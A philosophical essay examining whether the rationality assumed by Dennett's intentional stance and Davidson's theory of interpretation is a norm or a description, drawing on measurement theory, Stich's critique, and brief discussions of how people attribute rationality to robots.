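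Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, and that a human player's best hope was to treat the computer much like a human opponent. For example, if she thinks it has information about her weakness for exchanging knights and bishops, she should expect it to take advantage. At this point Dennett used "rationality" to mean only optimal design for a given goal. That is a norm-relative description, since calling a move the best way to win doesn't imply that anybody ought to win.

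The intentional stance saves a great deal of work, but it introduces a new kind of error. Suppose the program always overlooks a certain trap. A programmer who knows about the flaw can predict the blunder from the design stance, while a player who expects the program to make the best move will be surprised when it falls into the trap.

Dennett thought that people predict what animals will do by assuming that they are rational. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at the hole on its left and some cheese on its right, almost anyone would predict that it will go right, even without having read about maze experiments. In doing so, people credit the mouse with two beliefs, that there is a cat to the left and that if there is a cat to the left it had better not go left, and they assume that it will draw the conclusion. If the mouse might believe both things and still walk up to the cat, we couldn't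 use its beliefs to predict where it will go.

This is Dennett's main argument for the rationality assumption. It shows that anyone who predicts behaviour from beliefs and desires needs some rule for inferring the behaviour, but not yet that the rule has to be one of good reasoning.

### The recipe, and where "ought" enters it

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, set out the intentional stance as a procedure:

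1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same considerations.
4. Work out what it ought to do in light of those beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do that.

Dennett's rule for beliefs is to ascribe the ones the system ought to have given its evidence. These are all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. A woman in a crowded room could easily learn the ratio of people in spectacles to people in trousers, but she probably hasn't, because she doesn't care. By contrast, if a man watched somebody load a gun and then says he didn't know it was loaded, hardly anyone will believe him. Dennett thought false beliefs need a special explanation, which would consist mainly of true beliefs. A drinker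 who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the next barstool is right that he is in a bar, that the stool is about a yard away, and that he seems to see a snake.

In the step about desires, "ought" concerns what is good for the creature. Dennett's list of basic desires includes survival, food, comfort, procreation and the absence of pain. The predictor adds desires for whatever the creature believes will help it get these. The last step uses a third "ought", which concerns means to ends. A creature can meet one of these standards without meeting another. The man who collects bus tickets with numbers divisible by seven acts sensibly on his desires, but nobody would have guessed those desires from his biological needs.

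Dennett wrote that such predictions have "a normative or logical basis rather than an empirical one". He predicted that if someone asks a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred will say thirty-five. To predict this, he needed to know arithmetic but nothing about how mathematicians' brains work. He expected the prediction to hold equally well for any Martians people could talk to.

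Dennett treated the norm as a condition for ascribing beliefs at all, not as an instruction to believers. "Believe the truth" is useless advice, because everybody already takes their own beliefs to be true. Unless a creature's beliefs were mostly true, and a speaker's statements about his own beliefs mostly accurate, the concept of belief would have no application. This is close to Davidson's view that rationality is a constitutive condition of having attitudes.

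Dennett gave a different reason for expecting creatures to meet the condition. He thought natural selection has produced animals that largely believe what they ought to believe and want what they ought to want. Travellers who found moving, multiplying things on a distant planet could work out what endangers and sustains them, and begin to ascribe beliefs and desires on that basis. The travellers would use the norm to make predictions, which would come true because evolution had made the creatures largely rational. But the assumption that these creatures are rational is then also a factual claim about what selection has produced, and it could be false.

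### Why Dennett thought predictability was enough

According to Dennett, being a believer is just being a system whose behaviour someone can reliably predict from the intentional stance. To believe a particular thing is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief.

An obvious worry is that, on this view, everything has beliefs and desires. We could say that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, and so predict that it will stay put. Dennett excluded the lectern because the intentional stance adds no predictive power here. We already knew the lectern would stay where it was, and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

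The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a harder problem. If Martians could predict every human movement from the positions of particles, they would no more need the intentional stance for people than engineers need it for a thermostat. People would then seem to be believers only from the point of view of less capable observers.

Dennett replied that the Martians would miss a real regularity. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords would move when he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But they would not see what those movements have in common with countless others, by him or by somebody else, that would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. In another example, Mrs. Gardner answers the telephone, says, "You're coming home early?" and then asks for a bottle of wine. An eavesdropper can predict that a car will arrive within the hour and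 that someone will get out holding a bottle. A Martian could make the same prediction only by calculating the whole journey, including the braking that prevents a crash five miles away.

Dennett's critics still suspected him of treating beliefs as useful fictions, and he gave them some reason to. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore quote a 1987 passage in which he described an emerging consensus that "strictly speaking, ontologically speaking, there are no such things as beliefs". In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defended what he called a mild realism and offered a precise test for when a pattern is real.

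A picture made up of 900 black or white dots, in ten rows of ninety, takes 900 bits to describe dot by dot. If each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, a much shorter description will do. If a few dots are wrong, the description can give the rule and list the exceptions. As the errors multiply, the list grows, until the description is no shorter than the dot-by-dot report. Dennett proposed that a pattern exists in some data if there is any description of the data shorter than the dot-by-dot report, whether or not anybody ever thinks of it.

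He then applied this to John Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and every other cell is off. An observer who knows this rule can predict everything that will happen on the grid. Someone could in principle arrange trillions of cells so that they worked as a computer playing chess. An observer who recognized the arrangement could stop calculating cells and instead work out White's best move. She would sometimes risk being wrong, because the program might play badly or a stray group of cells might wreck the machine, but she would save an enormous amount of work.

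This is a good answer to the charge that the patterns exist only in the observer's mind. How much the chess description saves is a fact about the grid, even though someone who attended only to cells would never notice a game of chess. The test also uses no normative words, and AI researchers have since built formal measures of agency on related ideas. But the observer can't predict anything from the chess description unless she knows what would count as a good move. Similarly, a person's behaviour can fit a pattern of beliefs and desires only if something determines what those beliefs and desires would lead a person to do. Dennett's answer was rationality, so the test for patterns relies on that notion without making it any more exact.

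The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, keeps Dennett's test but rejects it as a definition. List takes it as evidence that a system really is an agent if people can explain it well from the intentional stance, and especially if they cannot explain it well otherwise, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that there is gravity. He adds that a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but the ability doesn't consist in having the licence.

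On List's view, the intentional stance is a way of detecting agency, much as a thermometer is a way of measuring temperature. The rationality assumption might then belong only to the method of detection, and agency itself need not be normative. But List defines an agent as something that acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. If Davidson was right that a state counts as a belief only when it meets rational standards, then agency that involves beliefs is still normative on List's definition.

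### Where Dennett and Davidson part

Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs, but Dennett was willing to ascribe them even to thermostats. He granted a thermostat perhaps half a dozen, such as the belief that the room is too cold. But the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so he thought these beliefs were hardly about rooms or heat. Engineers could give the thermostat an eye that recognizes shivering people, the information that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition would leave fewer other jobs it could do and make its states more definitely about heating this room. Dennett saw no particular moment in this process at which real belief begins.

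Many people will feel that the plain thermostat doesn't belong on the scale, and the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a way to exclude it in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. Under his "unity condition", intentional concepts are legitimate only when they unify episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A hungry cat may scratch at a cupboard, cry or follow its owner about, and the common feature of these actions is that each might get it fed. A thermostat's simple mechanism already gives a single explanation for all its switching on and off. The amendment seems sensible, and it leaves most animals where Dennett wanted them.

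Dennett thought language changes what people can believe and want, though he didn't treat it as a requirement for belief. If a man said nothing, nobody could ascribe to him a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. Language also makes attitudes look sharper than they are. Dennett imagined a waiter who answers a request for baked beans with "How many?" People constantly have to put their attitudes into words more exact than the attitudes were, and may come to think of beliefs as sentences stored in the head.

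In *Real Patterns* Dennett also rejected Davidson's demand for a strict law behind every cause. A sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more passers-by will understand it. Changing the lettering makes much less difference than changing the meaning. Anyone who discovers this by experiment has discovered a cause, Dennett argued, whether or not a strict law lies behind it.

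For the comparison with temperature, Davidson and Dennett's most important disagreement is about rival interpretations. Davidson thought that two equally good interpretations of a person are like Fahrenheit and Celsius readings, which report the same fact in different numbers. Dennett called this analogy flawed. He imagined two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of what she thinks, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can count it as one of the errors he always expected, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted what she would order for dinner. Dennett held that if both predicted her equally well over the years, there might be no further fact about which of them had described her real beliefs.

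Fahrenheit and Celsius thermometers never disagree about whether a pond will freeze. But if Dennett was right about Ella, belief does not always obey the principle of single value, which Regnault relied on to test his thermometers. Dennett expected this to matter little in practice, because so much evidence constrains how we can interpret a human being. The computer scientist John McCarthy compared the problem to a long coded message, which is unlikely to have two unrelated solutions.

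### Stich's dilemma

People make mistakes, which is a difficulty for Dennett's claim that believers are rational. Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011, first published in 1981) turns this into a dilemma. Either "rational" means ideally rational, and people don't qualify, or it means something weaker, and Dennett must say what.

Stich called the first option the hard line. On this view, some ordinary explanations in terms of belief make no sense, because an ideally rational system believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer two cents too little change, she assumes that he is bad at sums, not that he thinks quarters are worth 23 cents or that he is a cheat. An astronaut may send his craft into a spin because he forgot to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window. Desires raise the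 same problem. A man who knows that chocolate will give him a week of painful hives may still badly want the chocolate bar at the checkout.

People also hold each other responsible on the basis of what an imperfect reasoner could have known. Stich imagined Oscar, a safety engineer who fails to stop an operation that causes an explosion. Oscar's data logically implied an equation that any competent engineer would have recognized as a warning, but he has an excellent excuse, because nobody could have known that the data implied it until a Cambridge professor proved a new theorem six months later. Otto, a junior employee, only had to order an evacuation when a red light flashed, and he failed to do it. He can't excuse himself by saying that he had memorized the rule and seen the light, but that it never occurred to him to act. Stich concluded that people look for hidden motives or beliefs when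 they can't imagine making the same mistake themselves, and otherwise accept that people reason badly.

Stich gave two reasons to doubt that evolution brings real reasoners closer to ideal ones, as Dennett might hope. First, natural selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that avoids every food similar to one that once made it ill will have many false beliefs, but will live longer as a result. Second, a logically invalid method of reasoning can still usually give the right answer. If Dennett instead defined "rational" as whatever selection favours, a predictor would have to study a creature's body, surroundings and history to know what was rational for it. The intentional stance was attractive because it seemed to make that work unnecessary.

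On the second option, the soft line, a predictor starts from the ideal and then allows for the limits of a given creature's memory and reasoning. Stich preferred this, but Dennett had been wary of it. In 1971 he compared fixing a permissible level of error to adding an "Official Tolerance Rule" to chess, under which a game with up to three illegal moves would be legal. If bad players make three illegal moves in an average game without noticing, they are still breaking the rules of chess rather than following the rules of some other game.

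The chess analogy explains how a norm can apply to people who fall short of it, but it depends on chess having a rulebook. Stich doubted that belief has one. He asked whether Descartes ought to have believed his own theory of vortices, and whether a frog ought to believe that there is a fly to its right or only that there is food there. Logic, decision theory and evolution suggest different answers, and often none. Stich proposed to do without the ideal of rationality. On his account, people ascribe a belief by comparing someone's state with one they might be in themselves, so they can make sense of familiar mistakes but struggle with very strange ones.

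### Dennett's refusal to define rationality

Dennett replied in "Making Sense of Ourselves" (1981), later a chapter of *The Intentional Stance*. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, quotes the central passage: "What then do I say rationality is? I don't say." Dennett said only that rationality was neither believing everything that follows from one's beliefs nor being logically consistent.

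This rules out the simplest version of the hard line, since Oscar can now be rational without believing the equation. It is harder to reconcile with *True Believers*, where the predictor starts by assuming that people believe all the implications of their beliefs and never contradict themselves. Dennett could treat that assumption as a convenient starting point and drop it as soon as it fails, but then we could not learn from it what a creature must be like to have beliefs.

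Dennett also discussed mistakes in *True Believers*, where he compared someone who seems to hold contradictory beliefs to a partly melted amplifier, for which nobody can draw a correct wiring diagram. In such cases there may be no fact about exactly what the person believes. This is plausible for the boy at the lemonade stand, at the moment when he hands over the wrong coins and thinks they are right. It is much less plausible for the astronaut, because he knew about the asteroid and forgot to allow for it.

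Dennett's refusal to define rationality matters little if he claims only that people predict each other by asking what it would make sense to do. People ranked buckets of water by warmth long before anyone could define temperature, and they can similarly often agree that a mouse would be foolish to walk up to a cat. The refusal becomes a problem when people disagree or the case is unfamiliar. As Datteri points out, a predictor who wants precise results has to specify which actions are available and how to work out and value their consequences, and Dennett specified none of this.

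Dennett's refusal to define "rational" does more damage to his claim about what belief is. According to Stich, Dennett hoped to do for belief what the logician Alonzo Church had done for calculation. Church proposed replacing the intuitive idea of an effective procedure with an exact mathematical one, a kind of replacement Carnap called explication. But Church had an exact concept to offer, whereas Dennett defined belief in terms of rational behaviour and left "rational" undefined, so his definition of belief is still vague. This doesn't show that "rational" can't be defined, because Dennett declined to give a definition rather than giving one that failed.

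### Explaining robots without assuming they are rational

Researchers have tried to measure whether people take the intentional stance toward robots. Many use questionnaires that show a robot doing something and ask people to choose between a description that mentions mental states and one that doesn't. Datteri objects that such tests detect only whether people ascribe beliefs and desires to the robot, not whether they also expect it to act rationally.

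The difference affects what people do. When a robotic vacuum cleaner's battery light comes on and it turns towards the kitchen, its owner may expect it to go to the docking station there. If she remembers leaving a bin in the way, she will move it. A pedestrian may think an approaching driverless car wants to avoid hurting her, but she still has to decide whether it will act sensibly on that desire. She might think it sometimes acts irrationally, or that its desires lead to its behaviour in some regular way that has nothing to do with rationality.

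People can also assume rationality without ascribing mental states. Datteri's example is the "rational analysis" of the psychologist John Anderson, who predicted behaviour by working out what would be optimal for a given goal in a given environment. Anderson could say that a memory system has the goal of retrieving useful information without saying that it wants anything.

Datteri takes no side on whether Dennett's rationality assumption is too strong, and he describes how people might think about robots without reporting an experiment that shows how often they do. But the pedestrian example shows the gap in Dennett's argument about the mouse. The pedestrian needs some rule for predicting the car's behaviour from its desires, and she could use one she has learned from watching cars. Dennett could answer that she would have to watch a great many cars first, whereas someone who assumes rationality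 can make a prediction on first meeting one. That is a real advantage, particularly in new situations, but it doesn't make the assumption indispensable. A learned rule would only describe how cars behave, not how they ought to behave.

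## The view that the rationality conditions describe agents and do not judge them

The rationality assumption may be a description, like a generalization about how driverless cars behave, but a more basic one. It may state a condition that a thing has to meet before anyone can sensibly credit it with preferences at all. In *Mental Events*, Davidson compares this to the conditions for assigning lengths. We can assign lengths to sticks only if "longer than" puts them in an order, but this condition is not a norm that the sticks ought to follow. If the conditions for having preferences are norms, comparing them with the conditions for having a length should show where their normativity comes from.

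### "Warmer than" and "preferred to"

Davidson observed that measuring length, weight, temperature or time requires a relation that is asymmetric and transitive. "Warmer than" is asymmetric because a bucket can't be both warmer and colder than another. It is transitive because a bucket that is warmer than a second one is also warmer than anything the second one is warmer than. For length, with L(x, y) meaning that x is longer than y, Davidson wrote transitivity as:

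L(x, y) and L(y, z) → L(x, z)

If one stick were longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first, no numbers could represent their lengths, because the first stick's number would have to be greater than itself. Davidson added that unless "longer than" is transitive everywhere, nobody can consistently rank anything by length.

Since "warmer than" and "later than" are transitive too, the concept of length also requires a test, such as laying two sticks side by side to see which one sticks out. Together, transitivity and the test imply that nobody will ever find three sticks where the first is longer than the second, the second is longer than the third, and the third is longer than the first. If an observer seems to find them, she could give up transitivity, but then she would have no use for the concept of length. She could blame the test, but then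 it is unclear what she meant by calling one stick longer than another. Or she could decide that the sticks aren't rigid and changed size between comparisons. Davidson thought it a mistake to suppose that one of these answers must be the right one. He held that the laws of measurement, taken together, partly constitute the idea of a system of rigid physical objects.

"Preferred to" works much the same way. If a woman prefers a week at the sea to a week in the mountains, and the mountains to a week at home, we expect her to prefer the sea to home. If her preferences form a circle, no numbers can represent how much she wants each holiday. An observer tests what she prefers by seeing what she chooses. Davidson concluded that we can't ascribe an attitude to a person without a workable theory of their beliefs, desires, intentions and decisions, just as we can't assign a length to an object without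 a theory that covers all objects that have length. But he thought attitudes depend on the theory more deeply than lengths do, because what a belief or desire is about depends on its place in the whole pattern of the person's attitudes.

### From preferences to numbers

A scale of desire needs fixed points, as a thermometer does. Suppose we give the sea, which the woman likes best, the number 1, and give home, which she likes least, the number 0. To find a number for the mountains, we look for a gamble that she thinks exactly as good. If she is indifferent between going to the mountains and taking a 70% chance of the sea with a 30% chance of staying at home, the mountains get:

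0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

The end points are arbitrary. If we give home 32 and the sea 212, the mountains get 0.7 × 212 + 0.3 × 32 = 158. Converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the figures in the same way, turning 70 °C into 158 °F. On both scales, the step from home to the mountains is seven-thirds as big as the step from the mountains to the sea. But it makes no sense to say that she wants one holiday twice as much as another, or that 20 °C is twice as warm as 10 °C.

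Like De Luc's calculation for mixtures of hot and cold water, this one relies on an assumption. The assumption is that a gamble is worth the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their chances. Someone who hates uncertainty for its own sake might think the gamble is worth less.

The example also takes the woman's estimates of the chances as given. In the 1920s the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to work out both her beliefs and her desires from her preferences alone. He started with an event that she doesn't care about in itself, such as how a coin lands. One bet gives her the sea on heads and home on tails, and a second bet reverses the prizes. If she prefers the sea to home but is indifferent between the bets, she must think heads and tails equally likely. Anything she values as much as either bet is then halfway in value between home and the sea. Repeating the procedure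 gives a scale of values, which can be used to measure her other beliefs. For example, if she is indifferent between the mountains, at 0.7, and a bet that gives her the sea if a certain horse wins and home if it loses, she believes to degree 0.7 that the horse will win.

Ramsey's representation theorem states that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms, including transitivity, then we can assign numbers to her beliefs and desires so that she always prefers the option with the higher expected value. Davidson's *Could There Be a Science of Rationality?* (1995) pairs this with a uniqueness theorem, which says that the numbers for desires form an interval scale, like Fahrenheit temperature. Davidson stressed that we use the numbers only to keep track of her attitudes, just as a stick has a length whether or not we assign it a number. The theorems establish what follows if someone's preferences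 obey the axioms, but not that anybody's preferences do or ought to obey them.

The uniqueness also depends on assuming that she combines beliefs and desires by multiplying and adding in the usual way. Lyle Zynda pointed out that other representations fit the same preferences equally well. For example, we could multiply each of the woman's degrees of belief by nine and add one, so that they run from 1 to 10. She then believes to degree 7.3 that the horse will win and to degree 3.7 that it will lose. These add up to 11, more than the 10 that represents certainty, so her degrees of belief violate the laws of probability. But if we also suppose that she subtracts one and divides by nine before she weighs her options, she makes the same choices as before. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg later argued that we cannot use representation theorems to explain what degrees of belief are or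 to justify the rule that people should maximize expected value. So even perfectly coherent choices do not settle which numbers, if any, describe what is going on in the woman's mind.

### What a circle of preferences shows

Suppose a thermometer shows that one bucket of water is warmer than a second, the second warmer than a third, and the third warmer than the first. The experimenter will suspect that the thermometer is faulty or that the first bucket cooled while she was testing the others, but she won't criticize the water for the inconsistency.

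Suppose that the woman prefers the sea to the mountains, the mountains to home, and home to the sea. The experimenter can similarly suspect that the woman misunderstood a question or changed her mind halfway through. Or the woman may see staying home as sensible when the alternative is an expensive week at the sea, but as lazy when the alternative is a cheap week in the mountains, so that "home" does not name a single option. If none of these explanations holds up, the experimenter will probably conclude that the woman's preferences don't make sense, and may tell her so.

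People do hold each other to a norm here, but this doesn't show that the norm is part of what it is to have preferences. People would also call a thermometer bad if it ranked three buckets in a circle, each hotter than the next, because they want thermometers for ranking things. Yet a physicist could describe that thermometer completely without mentioning how it ought to behave. The woman does have a reason to sort out her preferences, but only because she wants to keep her money. If she will pay a little to exchange home for the mountains, a little more to exchange the mountains for the sea, and more again to exchange the sea for home, she can pay three times and end up where she started.

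A more important difference is that the woman can recognize the problem. When somebody points out the circle, she may decide that she has made a mistake and change one of her preferences. A cat that preferred three foods in a circle would not reconsider, and finding fault with it would be more like finding fault with the thermometer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* explains that Davidson understood irrationality as a conflict between a person's attitudes and her own rational commitments, not as a disagreement with somebody else. But an observer can give a norm-relative description, reporting that a person has violated her own commitments without sharing them, as a historian can report that a knight broke his code of honour. The circle therefore shows that some agents accept standards and sometimes fall short of them, but not that ascribing preferences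 to an agent involves judging how it ought to be.

### Using a norm's categories without its force

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder's *Donald Davidson's Theory of Mind is Non-Normative* (2003) supports this conclusion by distinguishing a norm's categorization scheme, which is how it sorts things, from its "force-maker", which is whatever gives it authority. For example, a medieval law might have divided clothes into those that a merchant's wife could wear and those that she couldn't, and the king's authority gave the law its force. A museum curator can still label dresses with the law's categories, although nobody has had to obey it for centuries.

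According to Schroeder, this distinction shows that Davidson's theory is not normative. Davidson sorted combinations of attitudes into rational and irrational ones, and held that only a creature whose attitudes are mostly rational has attitudes at all. This uses the categories of rationality much as the curator uses those of the law, without implying that anyone ought to be rational. Schroeder also sketched a normative version of the theory, so he apparently thought that someone could add normative force to it.

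Other philosophers go further and argue that a constitutive condition can't be a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* attributes this argument to Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, among others. They hold that the principle of charity settles what it is to have a belief, and so can't also be a rule about what anyone should do. No belief could violate such a condition, just as no triangle could have four sides, and it would be strange for a norm to be impossible to violate. García-Carpintero, in *Constitutive vs. Normative Accounts of Speech and Mental Acts*, finds a similar suggestion in the work of Kevin Mulligan.

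But some constitutive rules are also norms. The rules of ice hockey help make it the game it is, and players often break them. A player who deliberately jabs an opponent with his stick is still playing hockey, which is why the referee can penalize him.

On Davidson's view, an agent must be largely rational. This requirement resembles the rule for triangles, since anything that failed it would not be an agent. The view also includes many particular standards, such as the one against holding contradictory beliefs. These resemble the rules of hockey, since agents constantly violate them and remain agents. They could be norms, provided that something puts them in force. Hockey players accept the rules when they join the game, but nobody agreed to start having beliefs, so something other than agreement would have to put these standards in force.

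### Where an "ought" could come from

David Papineau thinks that standards of good reasoning get their force from whatever makes the truth worth having. In his paper in *Normativity and Judgement* (1999), a debate with Tanney, he argues that truth is a descriptive property, like the speed of a car. Nothing about speed implies that cars ought to be fast, but someone who wants her car to go fast ought to tune it well. Similarly, a gambler who wants to know which horse will win ought to study its record, and a doctor ought to examine a scan carefully because her patient's life may depend on it. The gambler's "ought" comes from what he wants and the doctor's from morality, rather than from the nature of belief.

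Papineau supports this with cases in which people would rather not know the truth. In one, an elderly man avoids evidence about his risk of cancer because it would upset him, and keeps his cheerful belief that the risk is low. He would need to act differently if he wanted his belief to be true, but he doesn't want that, and Papineau sees no other obvious sense in which he is acting improperly. If having a belief were alone enough to subject people to norms of evidence, the man would be thinking as he ought not to.

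A defender of norms of evidence can reply that the man does violate one, but that his peace of mind matters more. Someone who breaks a promise to save a life has still broken a promise. Papineau's example shows that other things can matter more than norms of evidence, but such norms could still exist.

Papineau also denies that evolution can supply the "ought". He thinks natural selection designed people's beliefs to track the truth, but not that they therefore ought to. His knuckles may have evolved for hitting people, but he has no obligation to use them for that. Dennett told predictors to work out what a creature ought to believe and want, and he relied on evolution to make most creatures believe and want those things. If Papineau is right, the evolutionary part of Dennett's account concerns only what well-designed creatures tend to do.

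Papineau acknowledges that his explanation works only if somebody can explain what beliefs are about without mentioning norms. He lists several theories that attempt this, including Fodor's. Roughly, Fodor held that a state of mind means *dog* if dogs cause it, and if other things, such as a fox at dusk, cause it only because dogs do. This account doesn't mention what anybody ought to think. Fodor and Lepore also answered no in their article *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?* On a theory like Fodor's, most believers could turn out to be rational in the same way that most people turned out to be right-handed.

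None of these theories has won general acceptance, and all of them have trouble explaining how a belief can be mistaken. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has yet fully made the opposing case that norms rule out a naturalistic account of meaning and content.

### Suppes on physics and psychology

Davidson argued that psychology differs from physics because it studies systems that aren't closed, aren't deterministic and have to be understood as wholes. The philosopher Patrick Suppes (1985), in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, replied that physics has all these features too. Quantum mechanics yields only probabilities. Physicists who measure a quantum system disturb it, so even if closed systems exist, nobody can observe one. And physicists studying fields or the origin of the universe have to treat their subject as a whole. Suppes agreed that psychology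 doesn't reduce to physics, but he objected that Davidson was holding psychology to a standard that no science meets.

Suppes also gave an example of a precise psychological law. In one model of learning, a child who hasn't yet grasped a concept guesses, and a child who has grasped it always answers correctly. On each trial, a child who is still guessing has a probability c of grasping the concept. If a guess is right with probability p, the average probability of a correct answer on trial n is:

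Pₙ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)ⁿ⁻¹

If p is a half and c is a fifth, the probability of a correct answer is 50% on the first trial, 60% on the second, 68% on the third and about 93% by the tenth. Suppes and his colleagues applied the model to children who were learning elementary mathematical concepts. The experimenters never showed the same display twice, so the children couldn't succeed by memorizing answers. An experimenter has to know which triangles are isosceles to mark the answers, so she applies a standard. But the equation predicts only how often children will meet that standard.

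Davidson had raised a further problem about measuring preferences. A man who takes an apple instead of a pear may want the fruit on the left, the red one, or the one he thinks more expensive. Repeating the test doesn't show which he wants unless the experimenter knows what the man would regard as the same choice. Davidson concluded that a theory of choice has to include a theory of what people mean by their words.

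Suppes thought this was an ordinary problem of experimental design. A physicist who believes that a certain force is moving the particles in a cloud chamber also has to rule out other causes. A psychologist can test for other explanations of a choice by putting the apple on the right or offering a green one. Psychologists have learned a great deal about which foods and sugar solutions animals prefer, even though animals can't explain their choices.

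Suppes seems right about the fruit example. The experimenter doesn't need an opinion on whether it is sensible to care about colour, because she can find out whether the man does. She has to assume that his preferences stay the same while she tests them, but a physicist makes the same assumption about a bucket's temperature while measuring it. The method is harder to apply to choices between gambles, which experimenters can rarely present without words.

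Suppes's comparison with physics is less decisive, because his list of shared features doesn't include norms. He pointed out that physicists describe their own work in terms of attempts and expectations, as when Ernest Rutherford reported what "we should expect" if radiation was all of one kind. But Rutherford was describing his own expectations and didn't attribute any to the radiation. By 1995 Davidson accepted that every system of measurement is holistic, and he thought psychology remained distinctive chiefly in how norms enter it.

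### One mind as the measure of another

In *Could There Be a Science of Rationality?*, Davidson described a theory that would work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings together. Its basic evidence is which of two sentences the person would prefer to be true. A rational agent can't prefer both a sentence and its negation to a sentence that is true whatever happens. For example, a rational agent can't regard both "It will rain" and "It won't rain" as better news than "Either it will rain or it won't". An interpreter could use patterns like this to identify the word for "not" before understanding anything else in the language. The interpreter could then, in principle, work out how strongly the person believes each sentence, how much they want it to be true, and what it means.

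Davidson held that norms enter this theory in two places. The first is its axioms, which he called "as precise and clear as any formal theory of physics", so he did not think that every norm of rationality resists exact statement. The second is its application. The axioms allow no inconsistency, and no actual person satisfies them perfectly, so an interpreter has to decide which beliefs and desires would make the best sense of what a person says and does. Davidson compared this to fitting a curve to a set of points, which physicists also do. But he thought psychology differs from physics because "there is a brain at each end", whereas a physicist treats what she studies as brainless.

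The interpreter's own mind also serves as the measuring instrument. People who measure lengths record the results in numbers, and everyone can agree about how numbers behave. An interpreter records another person's thoughts in her own sentences, as she understands them, and judges by her own standards which thoughts would be reasonable. If she doubts those standards and asks somebody else about them, she has to use the same standards to interpret the answer. Davidson concluded that she can't check this measure as she can check her understanding of numbers.

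The philosopher Julie Yoo, in *The Normativity of Intentionality*, separates several claims Davidson made about the normative element in ascribing attitudes. He held that interpreters rely on their own norms, that these norms help determine which belief or desire a person has, and that attitudes are by nature open to assessment, for example as justified or unjustified. He also pointed out that people use the norms of rationality to criticize and advise one another and to revise their own beliefs. Yet he thought statements about what people believe are true or false in the same way as statements about planets, so ascribing a belief to someone is not a way of praising or blaming her.

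Davidson gave an example of how norms determine what a person believes. Someone who believes that Tahiti is east of Honolulu should believe that Honolulu is west of Tahiti. If we are certain that a woman believes Honolulu is west of Tahiti, and we take one of her remarks to mean that Tahiti is west of Honolulu, we have probably misunderstood her. Davidson insisted that this is because a belief's logical relations make it the belief it is, not because people happen to contradict themselves rarely.

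This is a good account of why the interpreter should reconsider, but her conclusion barely depends on the word "should" in the rule about the islands. If we replace "should believe" with "almost certainly does believe", she comes to the same conclusion about the remark. Davidson was right that this wouldn't be an ordinary statistical finding, but that doesn't make it a norm. The impossibility of arranging sticks in a circle so that each is longer than the one before isn't an ordinary statistical finding either, and it involves no obligation.

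Jaegwon Kim interpreted Davidson as contrasting normative principles, which hold in every possible world, with physical laws, which could have been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for any sharp contrast of this kind. A purely normative principle would specify what a person ought to believe but not what she does believe, so it would not help an interpreter find out her beliefs. An interpreter can use a normative principle for this purpose only if people mostly comply with it, which means the principle must at least partly describe them.

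John McDowell held that the difference lies in the style of explanation, since we explain an action by showing that it comes close to what ideally ought to happen, and a physical event by showing that such events generally happen. The same article replies that explanations of the first kind could be available even if people hardly ever did what they ought to, in which case they would not support Davidson's claim that minds are largely rational.

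Davidson's point about the measuring instrument is harder to answer. A tailor who measures cloth against his forearm also uses himself as the standard, and he still describes the cloth. But he can check his forearm with a ruler, and Davidson thought the interpreter has nothing comparable. If two interpreters disagree about what makes sense, they may credit the same man with different beliefs, and they will have no neutral way to settle the matter. That would make interpretation less objective than measurement, but it wouldn't show that the man ought to think as either interpreter does.

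### Norms in the nature of belief

Some philosophers hold that norms are part of the nature of the attitudes themselves. Ralph Wedgwood holds that belief is by its nature subject to a norm of truth, so that the truth of a proposition settles whether to believe it. He also thinks that what a person's thoughts are about depends only on her rational dispositions, and he takes rationality to be normative. Nick Zangwill similarly holds that beliefs and desires essentially come with requirements to have other attitudes. On his view, a commuter who believes that every train is late, and that hers is a train, ought to believe that hers is late, even if she never draws that conclusion.

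If either of them is right, belief is a normative concept in the full sense, because saying that someone believes something implies something about what she ought to think. But on their view, norms of belief might also apply to a creature that seldom complied with them, just as a country's laws apply to citizens who ignore them. Someone could then accept that agency is normative while denying that agents have to be largely rational.

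The norm of truth has proved difficult to state, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. A norm that people ought to believe everything that is true would be impossible to follow. Some philosophers weaken it to the claim that a person ought to believe something only if it is true. But this version never requires anyone to believe anything. Taken literally, it doesn't even forbid false beliefs, since it implies only that nobody is obliged to hold them. It is also unclear how anyone could follow the norm. To know whether she ought to believe that it is raining, a person has to decide whether it is raining, and by then she already has the belief.

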